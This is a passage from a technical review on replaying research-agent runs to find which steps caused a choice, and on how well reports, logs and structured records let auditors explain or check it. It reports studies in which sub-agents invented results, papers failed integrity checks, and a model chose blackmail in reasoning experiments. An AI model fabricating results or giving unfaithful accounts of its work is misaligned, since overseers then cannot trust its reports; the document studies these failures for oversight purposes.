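A change that rescues a run doesn't necessarily correct the original mistake. *CausalFlow* (2026) looks for replacement steps that turn a failure into a success. Canale and Soulis point out that such a step isn't necessarily the earliest cause of the failure. For example, telling the agent at step 6 that B is untested might well send it back to B, even though it lost B at an earlier step.

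### Choosing the steps to test

Few investigators can afford to replay every step. Li and colleagues select at most four per run for their coding agents, using the score

$$
\text{score}(t) = \mathcal{H}_t\,\big(1 + \lambda\,\text{type}(a_t)\big).
$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_t$ is the model's uncertainty over the tokens of its tool call, $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the type of action, and $\text{type}(a_t)$ is 0 for reading a file, 0.25 for running a focused test, 0.75 for a shell command and 1 for editing a file. The score is therefore higher for uncertain actions that change something. Steps where the model was nearly certain are excluded.

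Training with these replays raised the share of coding tasks solved to 41.7%, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training that took the same time on the same hardware. This supports replay as a training signal, but it doesn't show that the selected steps were decisive. In the A/B/C example, the score would give weight to step 5, where the agent writes tools, but would leave out the compaction at step 4 because it is not a tool call.

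Token uncertainty can also mislead because a model can be unsure how to word a sentence when the outcome is already settled. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) proposes looking for shifts in the expected answer instead. At each possible stopping point, the method adds a short prompt such as "So the final answer is" and reads the model's probabilities for what comes next. It then selects the points where those probabilities change most. On mathematics problems, the extra prompts use about 1% of the computation in a training step.

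In one example, a model solved a competition problem in a chain with 128 possible stopping points. The researchers estimated the chance of success at each point from 16 continuations. Each method was then used to choose ten places to fork. Six of the ten chosen by token uncertainty fell in the region where every continuation already succeeded. The changes in the chance of success at the ten forks added up to 0.44 for those chosen by token uncertainty and 1.56 for those chosen by shifts in the expected answer.

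The reference curve is itself imprecise. A change of 0.25 between neighboring points counted as a turning point, but if the true chance is 0.5 at both points, two samples of 16 will differ by at least that much about one time in five. The wider comparison is more convincing, because a method based on shifts in the expected answer ranked first in all eight combinations of model and benchmark.

Forcing an answer picks up changes in the answer the model currently predicts, but it misses a plan whose consequences the model hasn't worked out yet. This finding can therefore hold despite its apparent conflict with *Thought Anchors*, where forcing an answer missed the most important sentence. For a research agent, the investigator could copy each state and ask the copy which explanation the final report will favor. The answer might shift after the misleading summary, but it might not change when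 the agent starts building tools for A, because A was already the predicted answer.

Another model can also read the log and propose a step, but its proposal still needs a test. When Canale and Soulis had 13 models diagnose the same failures, two models named the same step 62% of the time on average. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the others' most common choice more often than any other model did, yet it came only eighth at choosing a change that repaired the run. (That ranking is itself uncertain, since none of the differences between models survived correction for the number of comparisons.)

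Whoever writes the alternative action should also not know how the run ended. In *ToolAnchor* (Liu, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model read a whole failed run to choose the step, but wrote the new action from the earlier history alone so that it could not use the rest of the run to slip in the answer. On 100 failed visual-search runs, 23% succeeded when the agent resumed after an action written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 11% when it resumed from the original context.

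In the example, the best steps to test are still the ones the reconstruction marked. They include the crash and the compaction, which a search of only the agent's own actions would miss.

### Estimating from a sample of replays

An investigator with hundreds of logged decisions may want to know their average effect, for instance whether compactions generally make agents drop alternatives. Replaying only the suspicious cases would exaggerate it. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, first predict the effect $d$ of every decision. They then replay a decision with a known probability $q$ and correct the prediction:

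$$
\hat\Delta = d + \frac{S}{q}\,(D - d).
$$

$S$ is 1 if they replayed the decision and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is the difference in outcome between one continuation with the original action and one with an alternative. As long as they fix the prediction before seeing the replays, $\hat\Delta$ is correct on average even when the prediction is poor.

Individual estimates can look absurd. If the predicted effect is 0.10, the chance of a replay is one in four and the single pair of continuations differs by 1, then the estimate is 0.10 + 4 × 0.90 = 3.70, when no real effect can exceed 1. The variance shows why:

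$$
\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{\sigma_D^2}{q} + \Big(\frac{1}{q} - 1\Big)(d - \Delta)^2,
$$

where $\Delta$ is the true effect and $\sigma_D^2$ the variance of $D$. For a decision that changes the chance of A from 0.52 to 0.68, $\sigma_D^2$ is about 0.47 if the two continuations are independent. With $q = 0.25$ and a prediction that is off by 0.1, the first term is 1.87 and the second 0.03, so a better prediction would hardly help.

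Meng and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 decision points in a small artificial environment where they could calculate the true effects. The typical error fell from 0.116 with predictions alone to 0.067 with replays. Choosing the probabilities at random does not help with a single disputed step, so an investigator studying the summary in one particular run would do better to replay it many times.

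### Changing the evidence

The experiments so far mostly change the agent's actions, but others change the information available to it. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), for example, deletes one document from an agent's search results and replays the run from that point. An investigator could do the same with a paper that appeared to favor A.

Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents parts of earlier runs, including tool calls, results and reasoning, before they began a task. In routine tasks, such as training a model to predict chemical properties, one or two steps from a successful run raised the success rate. In tasks that depend on forming and testing hypotheses, such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, the rate rose only when the agents received nearly the whole successful run, up to the last step or two. Parts of failed runs had little effect in the routine tasks.

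If the earlier run came from the same agent, the experiment amounts to replaying a successful run from successive points, and the chance of success stayed close to its starting value until almost the end. The agents may have made their decisive moves late, or they may have failed to use early evidence well until the last steps nearly gave them the answer. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it suggests that a good start is weak evidence of how a hypothesis-driven run will end.

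Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested more directly whether an answer follows from the data. They took 18 benchmark questions about gene activity in single cells and made several versions of each dataset. One kept the relevant evidence, another removed it, and another reversed it so that a different answer became correct. They confirmed each edit with a statistic chosen in advance, then ran the same agents on every version.

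The agents based on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. Only 41% of their answers met three conditions: they were correct, they changed or raised a doubt when the evidence was removed, and they switched when it was reversed. In one run, the agent had to name the gene that identifies a type of blood-vessel cell, after the researchers had deleted that gene from the data. It noticed that the gene was missing but still gave it as the answer.

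Prior knowledge seems to be part of the cause. On ten of the tasks, hiding the gene names raised the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence from 58% to 93%. The fixed set of answer options probably also lowered the 41%, because an agent that loses the evidence for the right option can still rule out the others, and Zhang and Li don't count that as grounded in the data. With only 18 questions, the figure could shift a good deal on another set.

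The argument about single runs doesn't depend on the figure. For any run, two agents could produce the same steps and the same answer even if only one of them would have changed its answer under different evidence, so reading that one log can't distinguish them. In the A/B/C example, the investigator could replace the weak result for A at step 2 with a clearly negative one. If just as many continuations still end in A, the weak result was not what kept the agent on A.

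The edits need care because an agent can notice them. During development, one of Zhang and Li's agents discovered a swap from a file name stored inside a compressed file. Zhang and Li also included a version in which only the order of the cells and genes changed, to check that editing the files didn't itself change the answers.

### How many continuations it takes

Say an investigator wants to detect a real difference 80% of the time (the power of the test) and accepts a 5% risk of finding one where none exists. If the chances of ending in A are $p_1$ and $p_2$ in the two arms, each arm needs about

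$$
n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}
$$

continuations. For the summary, this gives 7.85 × 0.467 / 0.0256, or about 145. The table also shows what happens if the investigator compares two definite alternatives instead of the states before and after a step. It uses the earlier assumptions that half of all summaries are misleading and that A's chance is 0.25 when the agent starts with another explanation.

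| Comparison | Chances of ending in A | Continuations per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the summary | 0.52 and 0.68 | 145 |
| Accurate and misleading summary | 0.36 and 0.68 | 35 |
| Before and after step 1 | 0.40 and 0.50 | 385 |
| Starting elsewhere and starting with A | 0.25 and 0.50 | 55 |

If each continuation takes a day, the first comparison uses 290 days of agent time and the second uses 70. The second uses less because neither of its arms mixes the two versions, which makes the contrast sharper.

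A decision spread over many steps takes many more continuations to test than one made in a single step. Suppose the total rise of 0.60 is divided equally among $m$ steps. Doubling $m$ halves the rise at each step, which quadruples the number of continuations needed per arm to detect it. There are also more states to test, although each can serve as both the "after" of one step and the "before" of the next.

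| Number of steps | Rise at each step | Continuations per arm, at most | Total for all steps, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 98 | 390 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 392 | 2,700 |
| 12 | 0.05 | 1,570 | 20,400 |
| 60 | 0.01 | 39,200 | 2.4 million |

Testing many steps also produces false alarms. If no step affected the outcome, seven separate tests at the 5% level would give at least one positive result up to about 30% of the time. Guarding against this raises the 145 for the summary to about 230.

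Decisions spread over many steps do occur, at least in chains of reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. They selected chains that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint, then moved the opening sentences of each chain to a prompt that had no hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the wrong answer, usually with no sudden jump, so testing any one sentence would have found very little.

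The investigator can run far fewer continuations by testing blocks of steps first. The crash, the summary and the new tools together raise the chance of A from 0.42 to 0.80, and about 22 continuations per arm would be enough to detect that. If the block shows no effect, there is less reason to test its steps separately. But two steps inside a block can cancel out, as the first two in the example nearly do, so a block that shows no effect may still contain steps that had one.

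### When causes overlap

Changing one thing at a time can fail even with unlimited replays. Suppose that the agent's instructions also forbid it to retry an experiment, as they do in Atlas. The summary and the rule could then each be enough to keep the agent away from B, or it could take both together. The chances of ending in A might look like this:

| What is present | If either is enough | If both are needed |
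|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Misleading summary only | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Rule against retries only | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Both, as in the run | 0.68 | 0.68 |

If either the summary or the rule is enough on its own, correcting only the summary or removing only the rule changes nothing, so the investigator would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If both are needed, undoing either one lowers the chance of A by 0.32, and adding the two effects gives 0.64, twice the actual effect of undoing both.

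Shah divides the credit among steps using Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. In an artificial test where the outcome was known to require two particular steps, the method correctly gave them almost equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45, and gave a third step almost nothing. Shah has not validated the method on real research runs.

Shapley values also don't show whether a developer has to remove one cause or both to fix the problem. In the table, the summary and the rule get 0.16 each in both columns. But removing one brings B back if both causes are needed, whereas the developer has to remove both if either is enough on its own. It is better to report all four chances. Showing that the two causes interact takes about 70 continuations for each combination, or 280 in all, and the number of combinations doubles with each further cause.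 Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully deal with outcomes that several paths can produce.

### Edited contexts and changed agents

An investigator's correction may be text that the agent would never have produced. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubts or alternatives into a model's reasoning and measured whether it went on to choose blackmail. Handwritten sentences and sentences from the same model's other reasoning chains had little effect on the final choice. Sentences that the model itself had generated at that exact point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. If a hand-corrected summary doesn't change the outcome, this may therefore show only that the agent ignored the edit.

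The alternative is to rerun the compaction until the summarizer itself records the crash. The agent could really have received that summary, but it may differ in other ways, such as by saying more about C. Using both corrections helps, because one changes a single line and the other keeps the text natural. If only the rerun summary brings the agent back to B, the investigator should check what else changed in it.

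On some recent Claude models, editing earlier text can make the API drop the model's encrypted reasoning. The investigator should then drop the same reasoning from the unedited arm to keep the comparison fair, though the result will apply to an agent without that reasoning.

Replay also assumes that the agent hasn't changed. Shah notes that hosted models can give different outputs even at the setting meant to remove randomness, and reports how often a replay reproduces the recorded actions. Ordinary variation is harmless if both arms share it, but if the model has been updated or retired, the investigator is studying a different agent. One warning sign would be an unchanged arm that starts after step 6 and rarely ends in A. The original run may have been a fluke, but a changed model, a missing file or a faulty restoration is at least as likely.

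### Cheaper tests

The useful test that needs the least compute measures only the agent's next choice. The investigator gives some copies of the agent the misleading summary and others the accurate one, and stops each copy after one response. If the agent returns to B 10% of the time in one arm and 60% in the other, 11 responses per arm should be enough to detect the difference. The test doesn't show what happens in the rest of the run. The agent might return to B, crash again and still end in A, or it might build tools for A first and return to B the next day.

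Short continuations of three or four steps might show the immediate damage from a bad summary, as they usually did in Chen and colleagues' tasks, but they would show little about C and nothing about a later compaction that removes the correction. Running the copies on a smaller model would take even less compute, but it would measure that model's response to the summary instead of the original agent's.

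Some runs include experiments that cost too much to repeat. If the agent requests exactly the same experiment in a continuation as in the original run, the investigator can return the saved result. If the agent chooses to test B instead, no saved result exists, so the investigator can stop the continuation and record that choice. This gives the chance that the agent tests B, but not the chance that the final report is about B.

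An investigator who can afford only 20 full continuations per arm can reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a change from 30% to 70%. If 12 continuations end in A in one arm and 14 in the other, the test was too small to settle whether the summary mattered.

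## Whether the final report or a single trace can be a faithful account

Most people who rely on an agent's research will never replay the run. They will read the final report, or the reasoning logged at the step where the agent seems to have made its choice. A more thorough reader might read the whole log. Whether any of these explains how a run ended in A depends on what an explanation has to include.

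### Criteria

A faithful account of a choice has to contain:

- the steps that changed the chance of the outcome, and the direction in which each one changed it;
- the alternatives, and whether each one failed a proper test, had a test that broke, was still waiting, or never came up;
- what the agent could see at each of those steps, which may be less than the log holds;
- any accidents, such as a crash or a mistaken summary, that moved the direction without being evidence for it.

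A faithful account also has to agree with the results of replaying the run. Changing something the account names as a cause should change how often the run ends the same way, while changing something it leaves out should make little difference.

These criteria apply to the explanation, not the quality of the choice. An agent can explain a bad choice faithfully, and a report can give the wrong reason for the agent's choice of direction even when all its numbers are correct.

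No account can list every step of a long run, so whoever judges it needs a threshold. Let $M$ be the set of steps that changed the chance of the outcome by at least that threshold, and $N$ the set of steps that the account gives as causes. A step belongs to the overlap only if the account also has its direction right. Then

$$
\text{precision} = \frac{|N \cap M|}{|N|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|N \cap M|}{|M|}.
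$$

In the A/B/C example, five steps reach the threshold of 0.10: the decision to test A first, B's crash, the first summary, the new tools and the deferral of C. Listing only the summary as a cause gives perfect precision but a recall of one in five, while listing every event in the log gives perfect recall but very low precision. If no single step reaches the threshold, a faithful account has to include that fact and describe the whole stretch of the run.

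Replay also limits how strongly anyone can word the explanation. After the misleading summary, 68 of 100 continuations end in A, compared with 36 after an accurate one. Assuming that the misleading summary never turns a run away from A, it made the difference in 32 of those 68 runs, or just under half. For the one run the researcher has, "the summary made the agent choose A" therefore claims too much. She can write that the summary raised the chance of A from 0.36 to 0.68. (If causes overlap, she also has to change them together.)

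### Grading one sentence

Suppose the agent's final report contains the sentence "We chose A because early evidence favored it."

| Criterion | What the records and replays show | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that mattered | The early evidence was a weak result that lowered A's chance from 0.50 to 0.42. All five steps above are missing. | Fails |
| Alternatives | B's only run crashed and the agent put off C. Neither appears. | Fails |
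| What the agent knew | It called the result "inconclusive" at the time. Later, A was its best lead because nothing else had a result. | Partly true |
| Accidents | The crash and the mistaken summary are missing. | Fails |
| Agreement with replay | Correcting the summary, which the sentence omits, lowers A's chance from 0.68 to 0.36. | Fails |

The sentence may be partly right. Seeing the weak result lowered the chance of the run ending in A, but a clearly negative result might have lowered it much further. If an investigator replaced the weak result with a clearly negative one and far fewer runs ended in A, the early evidence would be one of the causes. The sentence would still mislead, because "chose" implies a comparison that never took place and "favored" overstates an inconclusive result.

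The agent need not be lying, either, since A does have the most evidence of the options left in its context.

A better version would be: "The agent tested A first because code for it existed, and got a weak result. The only run of B ran out of memory, but a summary recorded B as a failure, which made the agent much more likely to choose A. The agent then built tools for A and put off C, which needed new code. B and C remain untested." Writing this requires the log to establish the events and the replays to support "much more likely".

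### The reasoning at a single step

The agent's reasoning at step 1 was that code for A was ready to run. That may be the true reason for the order of the tests, and an investigator could check it by removing the code. But it can't explain the rest of the run, because most of what mattered hadn't happened yet. At step 5, the agent decided to continue with A based on a summary that no longer mentioned the crash, and even a candid model can't cite an event that is no longer in its context.

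*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) gives a small example of the same problem. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better in any one round by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The model could see only the last ten rounds. One opponent played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the model's previous move, so it defected only after the model had. As mutual defections filled the window, the model increasingly mistook this opponent for one that always defects. That explanation fits every round in such a window, and the model's own defection that started the pattern may have dropped out of view.

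Models can also fail to mention influences that are in their context. Macar and colleagues chose such cases as the starting point for their 2025 hint experiment, so it shows that these omissions happen but not how often.

Das and Dube looked for omitted considerations inside the model. Let $x_{\ell,t}$ be the model's internal activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, and $y_s$ its activation at the final layer and position $s$. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the first affects the second at the same and later positions, averaged over many texts:

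$$
J_\ell = \operatorname{average}_{\,s \ge t}\ \frac{\partial y_s}{\partial x_{\ell,t}}.
$$

Passing the result through the model's output layer ranks the words the model is poised to produce. Das and Dube report that concepts such as fear of exploitation or punishment appear in the early and middle layers even when the model leaves them out of its written reasoning.

That doesn't show that fear of exploitation decided the move, because a concept can be active in a model without affecting what it does. In the example round, the model also writes the word "exploit" once, 605 tokens after the earliest readout shown, so the written reasoning does mention the concept, but late.

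The text does have some effect, though. Das and Dube cite Lanham et al. (2023) and Chen et al. (2025) for the finding that reasoning models often settle on an answer early, after which the remaining text has little effect. But in Das and Dube's own 250 games, the model's view of its opponent settled at a median of 29% to 88% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the opponent, and its move settled only at 98%. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model ended up misidentifying tit-for-tat, it had identified it correctly earlier in the same reasoning, so quoting only the last few lines would miss the reversal.

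A choice among research options provides a different kind of evidence. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, on an invented task in which they had to work out a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of colored shapes. The systems had to pick four of 20 datasets that differed in difficulty. The researchers gave the datasets meaningless names and shuffled the list for every run.

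Agent Laboratory chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. A random choice of four would match these about once in 4,845 attempts. AI Scientist-v2 made 47.1% of its selections from the easiest of five tiers when the list included a best previous score for each dataset, compared with 18.0% without the scores. In any one run, a reader sees four dataset names and perhaps a sensible reason for each, so the effect of list order is visible only across many runs.

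It is unclear how far these findings carry over to choices of direction. In the games and hint experiments, the researchers knew the right move or had planted the influence themselves, and the whole decision fitted into one piece of reasoning. Open-ended research often has no right answer to compare with and no list of possible influences, so an omission is harder to detect. The sample goal in BRED's instructions may have been an unmentioned influence.

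On the other hand, an agent that works for days has to write down its plans and results to use them later, so more of what drives it should end up in text somewhere. The evidence shows that a stated reason can omit something important, but not how often this happens in research agents. It also comes from a small model and from systems built on models from 2025 or earlier.

### The final report

In the example, B was no longer in the agent's context when it wrote the report. This would be a problem even if every number in the report were correct.

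Kirgis and colleagues examined two papers that seem to have been accurate in that narrower sense. They read the raw model calls and all the committed code from both six-day projects and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. Sub-agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught every case before the final draft. The agents also dropped marketable claims when the evidence went against them. Before seeing any results, 7 of 11 collaborators who answered expected cherry-picking or something like it.

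Even so, the directions the agents took were hard to understand from the papers. One project was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The reviewer, an author of the original study, called the methodological choices "bizarre, and hard to understand" and thought the results came from choices made after the fact. The logs show that the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and meant to evaluate three methods. But when a quick test of the first gave some basic positive results, it disregarded the other two and stopped exploring after five hours.

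Two papers are a small sample, and other agents do worse. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote one paper on each of 15 open problems. A model acting as judge passed only 21 of the 135 papers for integrity. That figure depends on the judge. In a sample of 30 papers, a second judge using another vendor's model passed twice as many as the first. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore checked 256 claims from 18 papers by hand.

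About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's own files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A program that only searches the files for a number would accept 87% to 95% of these. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that tests whether the words around a number match the right source, and whether nearby decoy numbers would match just as well. Of the 85 claims it certified, people judged 78 to be traceable. But it certified only about a quarter of the claims it examined. Most of the rest were traceable too, so a failure to verify a claim is weak evidence against it.

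A report can misattribute reasons in much the same way. "A has the strongest evidence" appears in the log at step 7, so a checker who searched for it would find it. But the agent was using that reason to decide how to write the report, and the chance of ending in A was already 0.92. If the report gives it as the reason for choosing A, it replaces the explanation of earlier steps with a true statement from a later one. A checker would have to find the step the reason came from and establish whether the choice was still open then.

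### What logs add

Auditors do much better when they have the logs and code as well as the report. Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects for each of four methodological pitfalls, half with the pitfall and half without. They gave an automated auditor, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code. For each pitfall, the auditor received a description of what to look for and answered yes or no.

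| Pitfall | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | F1, paper alone | F1, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Test data leaking into training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Reporting only the best test results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 0.48 | 0.75 |

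F1 combines precision and recall as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of the auditor's alarms that are right and $R$ is the share of real problems it finds. Accuracy is easier to interpret here, because an auditor that always reported the pitfall would get an F1 of 0.67 with an accuracy of only 50%. The auditor was close to guessing when it had only the paper. It did clearly better with all the material, but still raised a false alarm on 30% of the projects without the pitfall.

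The improvement for data leakage is probably overstated. Leakage was absent from the natural runs, so Luo and colleagues added it to the code and changed the logs to match, which guaranteed that the extra files would contain evidence of it. A newer model might well do better throughout the table, but it still couldn't find evidence that is missing from the paper if the paper is all it has.

How the records are organized also matters. DiscoveryAgent, built by Queen and colleagues, saves its history as a checkpoint tree. The tree is divided into rounds, each usually testing one hypothesis, and each round is divided into queries, which are requests from a directing agent to one of its tool agents. For every query, the system saves the agents' conversations, the intermediate results, the report so far and the settings, along with a human-readable version. The code history uses the same round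 and query labels, so an auditor can trace a claim to the step behind it and then to the code at that step.

Two of the saved items are especially useful for studying a choice of direction. The first is each round's report, saved both before and after the system updates its memory, which lets an auditor see what the update dropped. The second is the list of candidate hypotheses, saved in rounds where a scientist chose between them. When DiscoveryAgent runs on its own, it proposes only one hypothesis per round, so there may be no list.

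Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a finished project on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them, for instance by inflating a figure, removing a caveat or misdescribing a method. They repeated this with five different selections. An auditor based on GPT-5.6 Sol found the altered claims with an F1 of 0.965 when it had the checkpoints and 0.268 when it had only the report. The auditor could also answer "uncertain", which counted as a miss. If it raised no false alarms, the lower score means it found about four of the 25.

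The same auditor did less well on records from two other systems, even though they contained the correct information. Kosmos, an automated research system, left one of the true values in a file that its main summary only referenced, and three of six auditors missed the inflated version. A coding agent's report dropped a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to select and evaluate its model. All three auditors missed this because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. The evidence of a choice that forms over many steps is also scattered.

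The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checkpoint tree. The three systems did different research and made different claims, and Queen and colleagues were testing their own system. Its lead did remain after they adjusted for how difficult the altered claims were.

They also gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour each to find problems in an agent-written paper containing 36 inserted errors. Four had the paper and the code. The other four also had the checkpoints and an AI audit agent that could search them. In the group with the audit agent, 14 of 33 reported findings matched an inserted error, with an average of 3.5 different errors found per person. In the other group, 1 of 21 findings matched, an average of 0.25 per person.

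The difference is large, but the group without the audit agent was not allowed to use any AI tools. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from the checkpoints and how much came from having an AI search for errors. Even with both, people found only about a tenth of the inserted errors on average. Some of the findings that didn't match an inserted error may also have been real problems.

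The records of a run can agree with each other and still be false. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested a program that checks whether each number in a report traces to its source. The program flagged all 49 cases in which the report, the results file and the run log disagreed, but none of the 25 in which all three contained the same false result. An auditing model from a different vendor flagged 23 of those 25 cases, and its reason was sound in 21.

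The claim that B did not work could also pass a consistency check. If the agent copied it from the summary into its notes and then into its report, all three would match, and an auditor could find the mistake only by reading the error log from step 3.

### Why a complete log is not an explanation

To find an altered number, an auditor has to locate the right value, which exists somewhere. But the log may not contain the cause of a choice as something the auditor can look up. It contains B's crash, the summary and thousands of other events, with nothing to mark which of them changed the outcome.

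Luo and colleagues gave Agent Laboratory two equally valid accuracy measures, one giving more weight to sequences with many shapes and the other to those with many colors. When the task description listed the shape measure first, the system reported only that measure in all 20 runs. When the color measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20. The logs showed that the system chose its measures while planning, but the researchers had to swap the two lines to learn that their order affected the choice.

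Kirgis and colleagues had full logs of their runs and still disagreed about why the agents failed to find better directions. Some saw a lack of creativity, while others saw agents locked into an early belief or unable to look far enough ahead. They warn that they may have more readily noticed failures that fitted their expectations.

Their task also required a paper and gave the agents no way to abstain. In the project on detecting changes in tabular data, the agent's early detectors failed, and it then argued that no such detector could exist. It may have believed that, or it may have needed something to write a paper about. Running the agent again with permission to submit nothing would help separate these explanations, but rereading the log probably wouldn't.

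### What a study of explanations would need

These studies tested auditors on factual claims, or on pitfalls they had been told to look for. None tested whether anyone can correctly explain why an agent chose one direction over another. DiscoveryAgent's audit agent answers scientists' questions about the reasoning behind a decision, but the experiments with altered claims and inserted errors did not measure whether those answers are right. An auditor could score 0.965 on altered claims and still accept the explanation "early evidence favored it", because the weak result in the log would seem to support it.

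A study of explanations would first need runs in which the researchers know what caused the system's choice. One of Luo and colleagues' experiments is a good model. They gave each system five finished candidate projects and asked it to pick the best, then reversed the candidates' test scores while leaving the training and validation scores alone. After the reversal, AI Scientist-v2 picked the candidate with the best training and validation scores 31.5% of the time, down from 82.0%. It picked the worst candidate on those scores, which now had the best test score, 49.0% of the time, up from zero. Because the researchers had changed only the test scores, they knew what had caused the shift. A study of explanations could ask the system for its reason each time and check whether it mentions the test scores.

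For choices of direction, researchers could plant a crash, a misleading line in a summary or a change in the order of the options. They would also need harmless events that look just as important, such as a crash from which the agent fully recovers, to catch auditors who blame anything dramatic. Replays would then show how much each event mattered in each run. At 35 continuations per arm, as in the misleading summary example, testing one planted cause in 40 runs with two arms each would take 2,800 continuations, so the first such study would have to use tasks that take minutes or hours instead of days.

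Separate groups of auditors would explain the same runs, each using a different source: the final report alone, the reasoning at one step, the full log, or structured checkpoints. All groups should have the same AI tools. The agent's own explanation could be tested in the same way.

The scoring would have to penalize false causes as well as missed ones. In another of Dong's experiments, an auditing model found 10.7% of the faulty programs in a set when it read them once. Over eight readings it found 30.0%, but it also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. An auditor who keeps proposing causes for a choice will likewise find more of the real ones but also name more that made no difference.

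In a harder test, auditors would predict the results of replays they haven't seen. An auditor who believes early evidence determined the choice should expect A to stay near 0.68 when the summary is corrected, while one who has understood the run should expect a large drop. Auditors couldn't pass just by telling a plausible story, and nobody would have to judge how convincing it sounds.

The control runs have no planted cause, but they still have causes of their own, so the researchers would have to replay them too. When Dong examined the auditor's flags on supposedly clean results and data, some turned out to be real defects he had introduced by accident. The researchers would also need to include choices that formed through many small steps, because planted causes are likely to be few and large. An auditor who can find one crash may do much worse when a dozen minor events each moved the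 outcome by 0.05.

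## Recording choices while the research is under way

At step 3 of the A/B/C example, the agent wrote "B crashed, untested". The note was accurate, but the next compaction removed it. An investigator can still find the note in a full log, but can't recover a reason the agent never wrote down. Both problems are easier to solve during the run, when the harness can store B's status outside the context and return it to the agent after each compaction.

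### A minimal decision record

Software teams already keep records of this kind. In 2011, Michael Nygard introduced the architecture decision record, a short document that gives the context of a design choice, the decision, its status and its consequences. When a new decision replaces an old one, teams keep the old record. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a running file of such records for research code that agents work on, with a field for the alternatives, and notes that few research repositories have one.

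According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), these formats have no place to record the rule or authority that settled a matter, what a status does not establish, or how to challenge it. Those gaps would matter for B, because "abandoned" would be a correct status but a reader could easily take it to mean that B had failed a test.

The table below adapts the format to a choice of direction. It shows the entry that would have kept B open if it had been written at step 3, just after the crash and before the first compaction.

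| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A: position encoding. B: length of the training texts. C: attention. | Agent |
| Choice | Continue with A for now. | Agent |
| Reason | Code for A already runs. No comparison of A, B and C on evidence. | Agent |
| Evidence | A: one weak result (link to results, step 2). B: none (link to error log, step 3). C: none. | Agent, with links checked by the harness |
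| Status | A: open, one inconclusive test. B: untested, run out of memory. C: untested, not started. | Agent, with exit codes from the harness |
| What would reopen it | B: a smaller batch or more memory. Try this before reporting on A. C: code for a first test. | Agent |
| Author and time | Model version, step number and clock time | Harness |
| Checkpoint | Pointer to the state saved after step 3, including the prompt as the model received it | Harness |

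The status field does most of the work. It should accept only a fixed set of values, such as "negative result", "inconclusive result", "test did not run", "deferred" and "not started", and the harness should reject "negative result" without a link to a completed test. "B did not work" would then be impossible to enter. (Unlike Kwon's labelled fields, the entry doesn't have to survive compression.)

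If the agent used this entry the way it would use an accurate summary, the chance of ending in A after step 4 would be 0.36 instead of 0.68. The agent might still never test B, but the harness could attach the latest status of every option to the final report, so the researcher would learn that B and C were untested.

*Brain API* (2026) gives a rough idea of what an auditor gains from a record of alternatives. It describes a control layer that selects which capability an agent may use, and poses six questions an auditor might ask afterwards, including what else the system considered and why it rejected each alternative. An auditor could answer all six from the system's own decision records, but only two from an ordinary log of approvals and refusals. This is unsurprising, since the records have fields for exactly this information. A reader can also recompute each decision, because a fixed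 rule picks the highest-ranked candidate that the policy allows. Recomputing would work for AIDE's choice of a program to improve, but not for a choice a model makes in free text, which is why the minimal record needs a checkpoint.

### Who writes the record, and when

Asking the agent to keep notes is not enough. In five runs by Saha, coding agents with a working memory tool made at most one voluntary entry each, although the instruction files mentioned memory 32 times. In another run, the memory store already held four notes relevant to the task, but the agent made no memory calls in 114 turns.

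The harness should therefore request an entry at observable events: the first experiment on an option, a failed job, an approaching compaction, or a switch to other work. If it waited for the agent to notice that it was making a choice, it would miss most of a decision spread over time.

The harness should also fill in everything it can observe itself. In three of the five evaluation runs in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the agent mistook an old message for a new one after a compaction and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. The study therefore took all its times from a separate management agent's records. A four-minute error is harmless, but the same confusion could put a reason after the result it was supposed to precede.

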